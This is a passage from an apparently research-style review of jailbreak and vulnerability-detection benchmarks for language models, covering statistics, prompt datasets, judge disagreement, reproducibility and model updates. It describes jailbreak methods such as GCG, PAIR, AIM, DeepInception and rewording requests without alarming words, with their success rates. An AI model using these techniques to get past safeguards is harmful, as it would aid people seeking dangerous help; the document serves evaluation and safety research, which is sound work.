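where s̄ is the average result and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If similar items tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error bar widens.

The correction for clustered questions can be large. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error roughly tripled, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the error grew by only a tenth, so the number of similar items alone is a poor predictor of how much the error will grow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluation software 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.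 Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow for small datasets, and they suggest a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

Drawing more responses from the same prompts is similarly limited, because it reduces only the part of the uncertainty in an average success rate that comes from the randomness of the responses. The rest comes from the choice of prompts, and ten responses to each of 50 prompts still cover only 50 requests. In an example of Miller's, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repetition would remove only two-thirds of the variance.

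Subsampling can also make duplication worse. Golchin and Wetter point out that a small random subset of AdvBench may include several prompts from one group, so that a single harmful aim dominates the result. Beyer and colleagues propose that every new dataset come with a small fixed subset for teams that cannot run all of it.

### Who wrote the prompts

AdvBench appeared in 2023 alongside the GCG attack. According to *TwinBreak* (2025), a paper on another jailbreak, language models wrote some of AdvBench's 520 prompts. HarmBench later removed redundant requests, and StrongREJECT aimed to avoid both repetition and requests that no model could answer. These later datasets still resemble AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter found 25 AdvBench requests among StrongREJECT's 313, and they count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of four prominent datasets derived from them. If AdvBench's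 prompts are not typical of harmful requests, much of the field's research has the same problem.

The typical AdvBench request names a crime outright. Golchin and Wetter charted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found that phrases such as "without getting caught" recur. Few people with harmful intent would word a request that way. Most of the requests are single messages, so the datasets also leave out users who work up to a harmful request gradually, and Beyer and colleagues cite indications that models are less robust over several turns. AdvBench also includes questions about drug activities that are illegal only in some countries, so an answer is not always a failure.

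To find out how much the blunt wording matters, Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite each request without its alarming words while keeping its purpose and details. They sent both versions to ten models released between 2024 and 2026. The average success rates were:

| Dataset | Requests tested | Original wording | Reworded once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, near-duplicates removed | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
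| HarmBench, standard part | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT, without AdvBench items | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

GPT-4o, one of the ten models, complied with none of the 207 AdvBench requests in their original form. By the rule for zero counts, its true compliance rate should be no higher than about 1.4%. After the requests were reworded, it complied with 81% of them. The 1.4% bound is calculated correctly, but it applies only to requests phrased like those in AdvBench, because a confidence interval does not account for kinds of requests missing from the sample.

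Golchin and Wetter conclude that the datasets mainly measure how models react to alarming words. The effect is large enough to make some version of that conclusion hard to avoid, but many of the rewritten requests also moved the subject into an invented setting, which is a familiar jailbreak technique. The jump therefore reflects both changes, and separating them would require a version that changed only the words. GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data-labelling services and so has an interest in existing datasets being seen as poor. They also argue from general principles about how real attackers write, and did not compare the rewritten requests with any record of actual attacks.

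Results obtained in one language also may not hold in another. Beyer and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which Meta's researchers say that what a model learns about safety in one language does not reliably carry over to others, and that each language needs its own training data. The size of this effect is unclear because a lenient judge can greatly inflate the success rates of translated requests.

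A direct test of purpose-written data would run the same evaluation on invented and collected items. Sarkar's study of prompt structure came close to this. One model, Gemma 3 12B, gave largely consistent results on prompts that a language model had generated for the study, with an average overlap of 0.94 between repeated runs. On real instruction files collected from public software projects, the overlap was 0.85. In a second experiment with 11 models and real files, the overlap averaged only 0.22. But the rules were explicitly marked in the generated prompts and not in the real files, and the second experiment used a partly different set of models. Sarkar therefore does not attribute the drop to the origin of the data. The result is a reason to suspect that invented items are tidier and easier than real ones, though the task was not closely related to security.

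### Leaked answers and shortcuts

The main datasets for vulnerability detection seem better able to support conclusions, because they contain thousands of functions of real code from public projects. But if that code was public before a model's training data was collected, the model may have seen the test items, perhaps with the correct answers. With such data leakage, the test partly measures memory rather than skill. Evertz and colleagues judged that 47 of the 72 papers they reviewed had at least some data leakage or probably did. For 27 of the 47, the evidence was circumstantial, for example that the test set had been online before the model's training cutoff.

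They measured the possible effect by deliberately leaking test data into the training data. For each of three datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, they trained a small code model, CodeT5+, on 60% of the functions and tested it on a separate 20%. They then trained further copies, adding a larger share of the test functions each time. Leaking a fifth of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more. Readers could easily mistake a gain of that size for the result of a better detection method.

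Evertz and colleagues tested whether seven models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude, had memorized PrimeVul. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change, and asked for the rest. No model reconstructed any item, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 commit messages, in case its safety training was suppressing what it remembered, and still recovered none of the originals.

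Zero out of 100 is again consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. Based on the straight line from the deliberate leak, a 3% rate would add less than 0.02 to F1, too little to explain most published improvements. That estimate assumes that a model that has learned from an item can also recite it. A model might instead remember that a function was flawed without being able to reproduce its text, and the probes would miss this. Evertz and colleagues also searched web archives for the projects behind PrimeVul and found nothing, but they took their list of archives from a 2020 paper on GPT-3, so the search provides little evidence about newer models. They describe leakage as unlikely in this case but do not claim to have ruled it out. The safest test items are those published after the model's training cutoff.

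A model can also score well without having seen the answers, by relying on a feature that happens to correlate with them. For example, if most of the flawed functions in a dataset are long, a detector that flags long functions will score well, even though length is not a flaw. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or reliance on a spurious correlation.

Testing a detector on both a flawed function and its patched version can show whether it relies on shortcuts. The two versions may differ by a single line, so length and style give the detector almost no help. Evertz and colleagues cite research by Risse and colleagues in which detectors with top benchmark scores could not tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. Detectors could still score high after the researchers removed the structure of the code, without which a programmer could hardly find a flaw. The work dates from 2025 or earlier,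 and newer models may do better.

The detector in the first section's example shows how an ordinary test can hide this. It caught 15 of 20 flawed functions, with a precision of 60%. Suppose the testers add the patched versions of those 20 functions, and the detector flags 15 of the patched versions too. Its precision on these pairs is 50%, the same as flagging functions at random would give. Its original scores were correct, but they would not be evidence that it recognises flaws.

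### When a small set is enough

The usual defence of small datasets is that 50 prompts are enough to show a large effect, and the arithmetic supports it. If an attack raises the success rate from 2 in 50 to 45 in 50, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.5% to 14% and 78% to 97%, which are far apart. The conclusion would stand even if near-duplicates cut the effective sample to 20. With 50 independent prompts per attack and success rates near 50%, a team has 80% power to detect a gap of about 28 percentage points. Smaller gaps need more prompts or a paired test. A team needs the 1,560 prompts per attack required for a 5-point gap only if it wants to claim a gap that small.

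This defence of small datasets applies to much published work, including much of the criticism. The rewording experiment used about 200 requests per dataset, and chance or duplication could not plausibly account for a jump from 4% to 88%. The defence doesn't apply to tables that rank attacks separated by a few points, or to claims of near-perfect protection based on 100 failed attacks.

Careful selection can help a small dataset reproduce the score on a larger one, but it doesn't correct the larger one's flaws. The 100 questions that stand in for the MMLU examination work because researchers can check them against the full examination. Even 50 prompts that perfectly predicted AdvBench results would share AdvBench's reliance on alarming words. For attackers' real requests, there is no agreed full set to select from. It's also unclear whether prompts selected on today's attacks would be representative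 of the next one.

Adding more prompts of the same kind would not help either, because a larger dataset reduces chance error but not bias. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of the requests real users make, but a dataset's requests are easier and its expected success rate is 60%. With 30 successes on 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 45% to 74%, which contains the true rate. With 3,000 successes on 5,000 prompts, the interval narrows to between 58.6% and 61.4%, and a reader would confidently rule out the true rate. Similarly, a detector that relies on function length will do well on any number of further functions from a source where length and flaws are correlated.

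A large dataset is not necessarily varied. HarmfulQA has 1,920 prompts, but Beyer and colleagues call it highly repetitive and cite 20 prompts that each ask how to use cultural studies for a different harmful end. If the whole set came in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it would provide about as much information as 180 independent prompts. CoCoNot has 3,528 prompts, but they include requests that some developers are willing to let their models answer. A team with a fixed budget would often learn more from 200 requests from varied sources than from either dataset.

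### What would settle the matter

A paired experiment would settle the question for jailbreaks. Researchers would take several hundred harmful requests from the logs of live services and write an AdvBench-style counterpart to each, with the same aim. They would then run the same attacks on both versions, with the same models, number of tries and judge. Beyer and colleagues suggest WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, as a source of realistic requests. Researchers would have to count repeated requests from one user as a group. About 190 independent pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference if the correlation within pairs were around 0.5.

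The ranking of the attacks would be as informative as their rates. If the ranking were the same on both versions, purpose-written datasets would be adequate for choosing between attacks, even if every rate was too high or too low. A different ranking would undermine most published comparisons, however many prompts they used.

Tests of vulnerability detection should use flaws that programmers discovered and fixed after the model's training cutoff, each paired with its patched version. Testers would report how often a detector flags the flawed version and clears the patched one, and separately how many false alarms it raises on ordinary code, where flaws are rare. Memorization or function length would not easily explain a high score on the pairs.

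## Whether results come back when the same model is tested again

A well-chosen set of requests is of limited use if a second team cannot run the same test on the same model and get roughly the same figure. Evertz and colleagues examined how often papers fall short of what this requires. They surveyed 72 papers whose main contribution depended on a language model, drawn from more than 1,000 candidates at eight conferences, four in security and four in software engineering. Two members of a team of 15 assessed each paper without seeing each other's verdicts, then met to resolve their differences. A larger group discussed the cases the pair could not settle.

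The reviewers checked for nine pitfalls. Three concern training data, which may include unvetted text from the web, text generated by other models, or leaked test items. Researchers may also accept labels from a language model without checking them, reward models for taking shortcuts, cut off long inputs, use one fixed prompt for every model, or draw conclusions about models they did not test. They may also fail to say exactly which model they used.

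All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, fully or in part, and the original researchers had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. Researchers who relied on unchecked labels from a language model usually mentioned the problem. No researchers discussed their failure to identify the model, which affected 62 papers and so alone explains most of the finding that every paper had a pitfall.

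A pitfall is a reason a result might be wrong or hard to repeat, which is weaker than evidence that it is wrong. The reviewers also included pitfalls they judged likely but not certain. They did not rerun the 72 experiments, which would be necessary to learn how many of the results can be reproduced.

### Attempts to repeat published results

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published results. They began with 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models and published their materials, all from two 2024 conferences. Only five were fit to rerun. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five; two appeared to be partly reproducible, and three did not appear to be reproducible at all. The sample is very small, and zero successes in five attempts is consistent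 with a true success rate as high as 45%. The other 13 studies are at least as worrying, because nobody could check their results.

Fang and colleagues report much better results for jailbreaks. The success rates of the 30 attacks that their automated system rebuilt differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, but the positive and negative gaps largely cancelled out, leaving a mean of +0.26. Eighteen of the attacks came within 5 points of the published rate, and 24 came within 10.

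Some gap is inevitable because of chance. The published rates average 84%. If two teams tested an attack with that true rate, each on its own 50 requests, their results would differ by nearly 6 points on average through chance alone. The difference would be smaller if both teams used the same 50 requests. A mean gap of 5.7 points is therefore consistent with some real differences between the original and rebuilt attacks, but not with widespread error or invention in the published rates.

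However, the 30 attacks are not a random sample of jailbreak research. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and they left out attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations, such as GCG, whose results are especially sensitive to small formatting errors. They tried to match one result from each paper, usually the one for the most recent GPT model in its main table. They had the original code for 22 attacks and only the paper for the other eight.

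The headline figures also reflect a repair step. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, a second coding agent looked for differences from the original, patched the code and reran the test. The system kept the patched version only if its success rate was no lower than before. Attacks that scored too high did not go through this step, and four of the 30 finished more than 10 points above their published rates.

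Fang and colleagues report that repair reduced the average shortfall of the six repaired attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would be between −1.5 and −1.8 points instead of +0.26, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The mean absolute gap would rise to about 7.5 points, and ten attacks instead of six would be more than 10 points off. These results would still be respectable, but investigating only low scores brings the average closer to the published one whenever first attempts tend to fall short, as they did here.

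An average difference near zero can also hide opposite tendencies. Half of the attacks had published success rates of at least 90%, and their rebuilt versions scored 3.2 points lower on average, while rebuilt versions of the other half scored 3.7 points higher. This is partly because an attack with a published rate of 98% has almost no room to improve. Similar success rates near 100% are also weak evidence that two attacks are the same, since quite different attacks can both succeed nearly every time.

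Fang and colleagues recognised this problem and made some checks that did not depend on success rates. For an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense, they ran the original and rebuilt versions on three requests. Both succeeded on the same two and stopped after 20 failed attempts on the third. They also compared the code of four rebuilt attacks with the originals, point by point, and found no fundamental change in how the attacks worked, only smaller ones, such as a temperature fixed at 0.5 where the original code picked a new one for each call.

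The largest gap came from an attack called SATA-MLM, which hides a harmful word and has the model work it out. Its success rate rose from the published 68% to 88%. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to better handling of retries, which led to fewer invalid responses. If so, the system built a better attack than the published one, which is useful for testing a model's defences but does not reproduce the original result.

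### Details that papers leave out

For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues compared the versions their system built from the paper alone with those it built from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with a published average of 77.0%. The code added 48.6 points for GTA, an attack that places the model in scenarios from game theory over several turns, but only 5.3 points for a simpler attack that presents requests as equations and code to complete.

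The result also depends on which language model turns each paper into a specification. The standard system uses Gemini 3 Pro. When Fang and colleagues replaced it with Kimi K2.5, the success rate of GTA fell from 100% to 46%. With no specification it was 94%, so a poor specification lowered the rate more than leaving it out. A human researcher could presumably misread a paper in the same way and might conclude that the original result was exaggerated.

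Even two careful teams can build the same attack differently. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. They changed one or two details at a time, always choosing settings that a competent researcher might use:

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, with a system prompt and strict filtering | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template instead of Meta's | 85% |
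| Filtering from nanoGCG, a popular implementation | 78% |
| Non-English characters and symbols allowed in the search | 73% |
| Lower numerical precision | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A chat template is the markup that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Filtering determines which pieces of text the search may use. A difference between 77% and 78% in GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B may be chance, but the range from 47% to 85% is far too wide for a paper to omit these details. Two teams could correctly report 47% and 85%, and neither could reproduce the other's figure without knowing the other team's system prompt and template.

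Some of these errors are almost impossible to see. GCG tries to make the model begin its reply with particular words, and some models normally put a space before the first word. If researchers leave out the space, the search has to overcome this strong tendency before it can make progress. Software usually removes such spaces when it displays text, so the omission doesn't show. Beyer and colleagues found that this mistake alone could cut the success rate on Llama 2-7B by 28%.

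Mistakes can also raise the success rate. Beyer and colleagues report that widely used implementations of GCG often fail to exclude inputs that no user could type into a chat window, such as special control symbols that the software normally reserves for itself. Another team using the same software would get the same success rate, but part of it would come from these impossible attacks. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing every attack as text that a user could send.

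Evaluations that use the same attack may not search equally thoroughly. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, but Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 250 because of limited computing resources. Their rate for GCG is therefore not directly comparable with one from the full 500 steps, and they state that they were not trying to reproduce the original papers' results.

### Judges that disagree

A team can rebuild an attack perfectly and still report a different success rate because it uses a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models and used three judges. One counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Another was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The last was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored responses according to the instructions of StrongREJECT. With 50 requests for each model,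 each of the first three rows below covers 150 cases:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the language model. No simple adjustment for strictness would reconcile the judges, because the classifier counted far more translation attacks as successful than the language model did, but far fewer DeepInception attacks.

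Souly and colleagues (2024) designed StrongREJECT, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, to catch attacks that stop a model from refusing but produce nothing useful. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

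score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the rating for specificity and c the rating for convincingness. A response rated 3 on both scores 0.5, which just fails Nguyen and colleagues' threshold, while ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which passes. The instructions treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal. A response that merely translates the request back into English should therefore score zero, although it contains no refusal phrase.

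This makes the 2.7% for translation more believable than the 96.0%, but it does not show that the language model judged the other attacks correctly. Nguyen and colleagues used a different model from the original StrongREJECT judge and did not check its accuracy in their setting. They also say that the code for scaling scores and selecting responses still needs verification. Qwen3-30B also helped construct two of the attacks it judged, including persuasive rewording, which it gave its highest average success rate.

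Persuasive rewording's maximum score on all 50 requests to Vicuna-7B is especially suspect, because for four of those requests every response contained at least one of the listed refusal phrases. Vicuna-7B may have added a warning and then answered in full, in which case both judges applied their rules correctly. Or Qwen3-30B may have scored prompts it had written itself too highly. Someone would have to read the responses to find out.

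Judges also disagree in large experiments. The comparison by Beyer and colleagues mentioned earlier used a HarmBench judge and a small StrongREJECT judge to score more than five million responses. The gap between the two success rates varied by up to 24% between models, and it varied considerably even among four models built from Mistral 7B. With so many responses, sampling error is negligible, so the differences reflect how the judges treat particular kinds of text. The comparison cannot show whether either judge is right.

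A judge may plausibly favour one attack or model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks with strings of nonsense characters may lead a model to produce confused text, which some judges mistake for compliance. They also cite a report that Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, had an unusual way of responding safely that two kinds of judge often marked as harmful. In another study, the judge passed responses that contained only an end marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

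### Correcting for a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the success rate. The usual calculation uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the TPR defined earlier, and its specificity, which is 1 − FPR. When the attacker draws one response per request:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This rearranges the formula for judge error that Chouldechova and colleagues use. Epidemiologists apply the same correction to imperfect medical tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 reports a success rate of 20%. The true rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 12.5%. If the invented team had found 10 successes in 50 requests with this judge, four or five of those successes would probably be false. Most requests fail, so even a small error rate among the failures produces many false successes.

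The correction is only as good as the estimate of the judge's accuracy. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the true rate would be 17.6%. If it were 0.85, the true rate would be 6.7%. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers check about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, which should reveal a very inaccurate judge. But even if the attack had really failed in all 100, the margin of error for a specificity of 0.9 would be about 6 percentage points, which covers the whole range from 0.85 to 0.95. A team that wants a precise correction has to check many more responses for each attack it compares.

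As noted earlier, false successes accumulate when an attack draws several responses. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of failed responses, each independently, the chance of at least one false success in 50 is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The invented team could report about 32 successes out of 50 requests even if the model never complied. If the team observed a success rate of 70%, and the judge missed no real successes, the true rate would be only about 18%. A judge that is right 98% of the time on single responses can therefore be nearly useless for this kind of attack.

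The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one response to a request will probably misread similar ones, so the errors concentrate on fewer requests and the total is lower than the formula predicts. Researchers can measure this effect directly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the judge on the complete procedure, including the step that picks one response from many, because accuracy on individual responses does not carry over to it.

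### Asking again without changing the question

Real successes accumulate in the same way. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, the number allowed for the method that Huang and colleagues compared with GCG. The number of responses allowed can therefore affect a success rate more than the attack itself does.

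The formula applies to one request at a time. Using the average success rate across requests usually gives the wrong answer, because some requests are harder than others. If every request has a 10% chance of success, sampling 50 responses to each will produce at least one success on more than 99% of requests. But the average is also 10% if a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, and in that case only 10% will succeed however many responses researchers sample.

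Nguyen and colleagues found that DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna-7B when the model gave one response to each. If all requests had been equally hard, five responses to each would have raised the rate to about 85%. The measured rate was 66%, probably because some requests remained difficult however often the attacker tried.

Chouldechova and colleagues used this distinction to re-examine a claim that models are more vulnerable when their settings make word choice more random. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random.

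More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance of success to some that had almost never succeeded before. These changes cancelled out in the average for single responses but not over 49 tries, because a small chance of success grows quickly with repeated attempts. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from combining random settings with many attempts, and an attacker limited to one response would gain little from the added randomness.

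Repeating a request can thus rival purpose-built jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2-7B by repeating requests. In the earlier study, which used a different judge, the rate on this model was 31% for a single response to the same requests and below 60% for most of the 17 jailbreaks. The test was lenient, though, because many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that any new attack that draws many responses should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of responses.

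In the similar test by Nguyen and colleagues mentioned earlier, Llama 2-7B responded 100 times to each of 50 more plainly harmful requests, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, a success was counted on half of the requests, compared with 80% for the classifier and all 50 for the judge that looks for refusal phrases. One of the researchers read through responses and, using an informal and subjective standard, estimated the figure at about 42%.

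Without the informal reading, the 50% would be almost impossible to interpret. If all requests were equally hard, a model that complied 0.7% of the time would comply at least once with half of them within 100 responses to each. But a judge that wrongly passed 0.7% of responses would give the same result for a model that never complied. It's also unclear from the paper whether Qwen3-30B scored all 100 responses or only one that another model had selected. The informal reading suggests that many of the successes were real, though a proper check would need several readers applying a written standard.

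Researchers can avoid most of this randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. The same software and hardware should then give the same response every time. Beyer and colleagues report that most robustness tests work this way, although chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness. A request that fails under greedy decoding may succeed in one response out of 50 when the chatbot is in normal use, and a persistent attacker could get that response by repeating the request.

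Nguyen and colleagues set a fixed random seed for their main experiment on two of the models, which helps other teams get the same responses. But they did not repeat the complete experiment with different random choices, so they cannot say how much the success rates would vary from run to run. They therefore describe their comparisons as observed differences and do not claim statistical significance.

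### When a reproduced rate cannot support a ranking

Fang and colleagues copied the choices made in the original tests wherever they could, which should reproduce the published success rate, and mostly did. Their results are therefore compatible with the evidence that small choices can change a success rate by dozens of points, which comes from experiments where those choices differed.

Reproducing attacks' published success rates is not enough to rank them. PAIR had a published success rate of 62%, and the rebuilt version got 64%. GTA had 100% both times. But PAIR was tested on GPT-4 with GPT-4 as the judge, while GTA was tested on GPT-4o with GPT-4o as the judge. The 36-point difference between the rebuilt versions could come from the attack, the model, the judge or the number of attempts.

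Fang and colleagues removed two of these differences by testing all 30 attacks on the same ten models with one judge. Which type of attack worked better depended on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many variants at random. On GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, the random variants did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from replies.

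The attacks in this comparison still used different amounts of effort, because Fang and colleagues kept each one's original settings. They argue that this tests each method as its inventors intended, and they separately report how much text each attack used. PAIR and GTA used much more text than some other attacks with competitive success rates. An attacker who pays for each response might well prefer a cheaper method.

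Changing the effort allowed for each attack can reverse their ranking, as in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier. In their main test on Vicuna-7B, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response. When rewriting had a single search and DeepInception had five responses, rewriting succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%. Both gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of 50 requests. However, the second test changed both the number of responses and the structure of the search, so their effects cannot be separated. The rewriting attack also made additional calls to the model to revise and check its prompts, so the two attacks did not use the same amount of computation even with equal limits on responses.

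Another team that repeated both tests exactly and got the same four rates would have reproduced one result favouring rewriting and another favouring DeepInception. It would still need to decide which response budget matched the attacker it was worried about.

This is why Nguyen and colleagues want researchers to report how success changes with the number of attempts. Suppose attack A always succeeds on 40% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance of succeeding on each response to any request. With one response per request, A succeeds on 40% of requests and B on 5%. Their success rates are about equal at ten responses, and with 50 responses, B succeeds on 92% of requests while A remains at 40%. A paper that tested only one response per request would rank the attacks in the opposite order from a paper that tested only 50, even if other teams could reproduce both results.

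## How model updates change or erase a result

A second team may have the original requests, code and judge and still fail to reproduce a result because the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. Some of these changes are obvious to outsiders, and some are almost impossible to see.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What an outside researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| New named model | OpenAI follows GPT-4o with GPT-5. | The new name |
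| New snapshot under the same name | The general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" moves from one dated snapshot to the next. | The switch, if the researcher reads the release notes |
| Unannounced change behind one identifier | A provider alters a model but keeps its dated name. | Only a difference in behaviour |
| Change around the model | A provider adds a filter, edits a hidden system prompt, lowers the numerical precision or replaces the serving software. | Usually only a difference in behaviour |
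| Retirement | A provider stops serving the model. | Failed requests, unless the old name redirects to a newer model |

Researchers can avoid the snapshot switch by requesting a dated identifier instead of the general name. They have no such protection against an unannounced change to the model or to the software around it, and they can't tell from outside which of the two changed. If a new filter stops an attack, the model itself may be as easy to attack as before, and another company that uses the model without the filter would still be exposed.

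Researchers who test an open-weight model control the filters, system prompt, precision and software, but they still have to say which model files they used. Evertz and colleagues give the example of Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model that Microsoft updated in 2024 without changing its name. The update significantly improved its benchmark scores. Microsoft published scores for both versions and documented the commit ID, which identifies one stored version of the files, so a careful researcher could tell the versions apart.

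A model released under a new name is the easiest change to see, but researchers often ignore it when they draw conclusions. The reviewers in the survey described earlier judged that 34 of the 72 papers had generalised, or probably had, from the models they tested to untested ones.

### Early evidence from ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They assembled 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every response by hand. They also put each question inside AIM, a popular public jailbreak that tells the model to act as an amoral chatbot in a story.

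With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. Chance could not plausibly explain a fall of that size. GPT-3.5 went from 100% to 96%, which is much weaker evidence of a change. Four questions changed outcome, all in the same direction, and if the two snapshots were equally vulnerable, four changes would all go the same way about one time in eight. Both snapshots had dates, so users could see that the model had changed. A paper that reported the 78% for "GPT-4" without the snapshot date would have overstated the June rate by 47 percentage points.

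The way the tests worked partly caused some of the other changes. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share of working programs rose from 52% to 70%. In another test, GPT-4 had to classify numbers, half of them prime and half composite. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% because the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", so a test with only composite numbers would have shown an improvement.

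A jailbreak judge can fail in the same way as the code test. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 explained its refusals in a paragraph in March but gave a one-line apology in June. A judge that looks for refusal phrases may miss refusals that a new snapshot words differently, so the measured attack success rate can rise even if the model never complies.

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 requests and repeated their tests every two weeks. Chouldechova and colleagues later used the same requests to test plain repetition. On 16 February 2024, the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" began to refer to snapshot 0125 instead of 0613. All the attacks in the fortnightly tests except PAIR became less effective. The new snapshot largely stopped jailbreak prompts copied from a public website and most attacks that disguise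 a request by encoding or translating it. PAIR and two other attacks that search for a working prompt, TAP and GPTFuzz, were relatively stable.

That pattern supports critics of fixed tests, who expect updates to stop published wordings but not attackers who can look for new ones. The February switch did not lower every success rate by a similar amount, so no single correction could bring older results up to date.

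Differences between studies can look like the effect of an update. Chu and colleagues also tried AIM on GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, and it succeeded on 62% of requests, twice the 31% that Chen and colleagues had found. Both studies used the same model identifier, but their requests and judges were different. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 38% of Chu and colleagues' requests and only 5% of Chen and colleagues' questions. AIM therefore added 24 points in one study and 26 in the other, though the close match may be partly luck. A reader who compared only the success rates with AIM might conclude that the model had become much weaker, but the studies' rates differed by about as much without the jailbreak.

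### Newer snapshots are not always safer

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models and of the open-weight Llama and Qwen families. It tested resistance to jailbreaks, accuracy on classification tasks with misleading wording, and the ability to reject false answers.

Of three snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one from November 2023 resisted jailbreaks best, better than the later one from January 2024. But the November snapshot was by far the worst at classification. Its accuracy at labelling ordinary sentences as positive or negative was 19%, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so poor recognition of sentiment alone can't explain the result. Liu and colleagues read the snapshot's outputs and found that it often ignored the required answer format.

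They also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters further on about 20,000 examples meant to make it safer. Its rejection rate against PAIR rose from 17% to 86%, but its accuracy on the sentiment test fell from 84% to 52%. The experiment shows that safety training can cause such a trade-off, but not whether it did so in OpenAI's snapshots, because OpenAI has not published how it trained them.

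More recent models give mixed results too. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts to four models that accept both text and images, and later to four newer models from the same developers. Professional testers wrote the prompts, half of which included an image, and human raters judged how harmful the responses were. The researchers work for Appen, which sells data services.

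| Developer | Earlier model | ASR | Later model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

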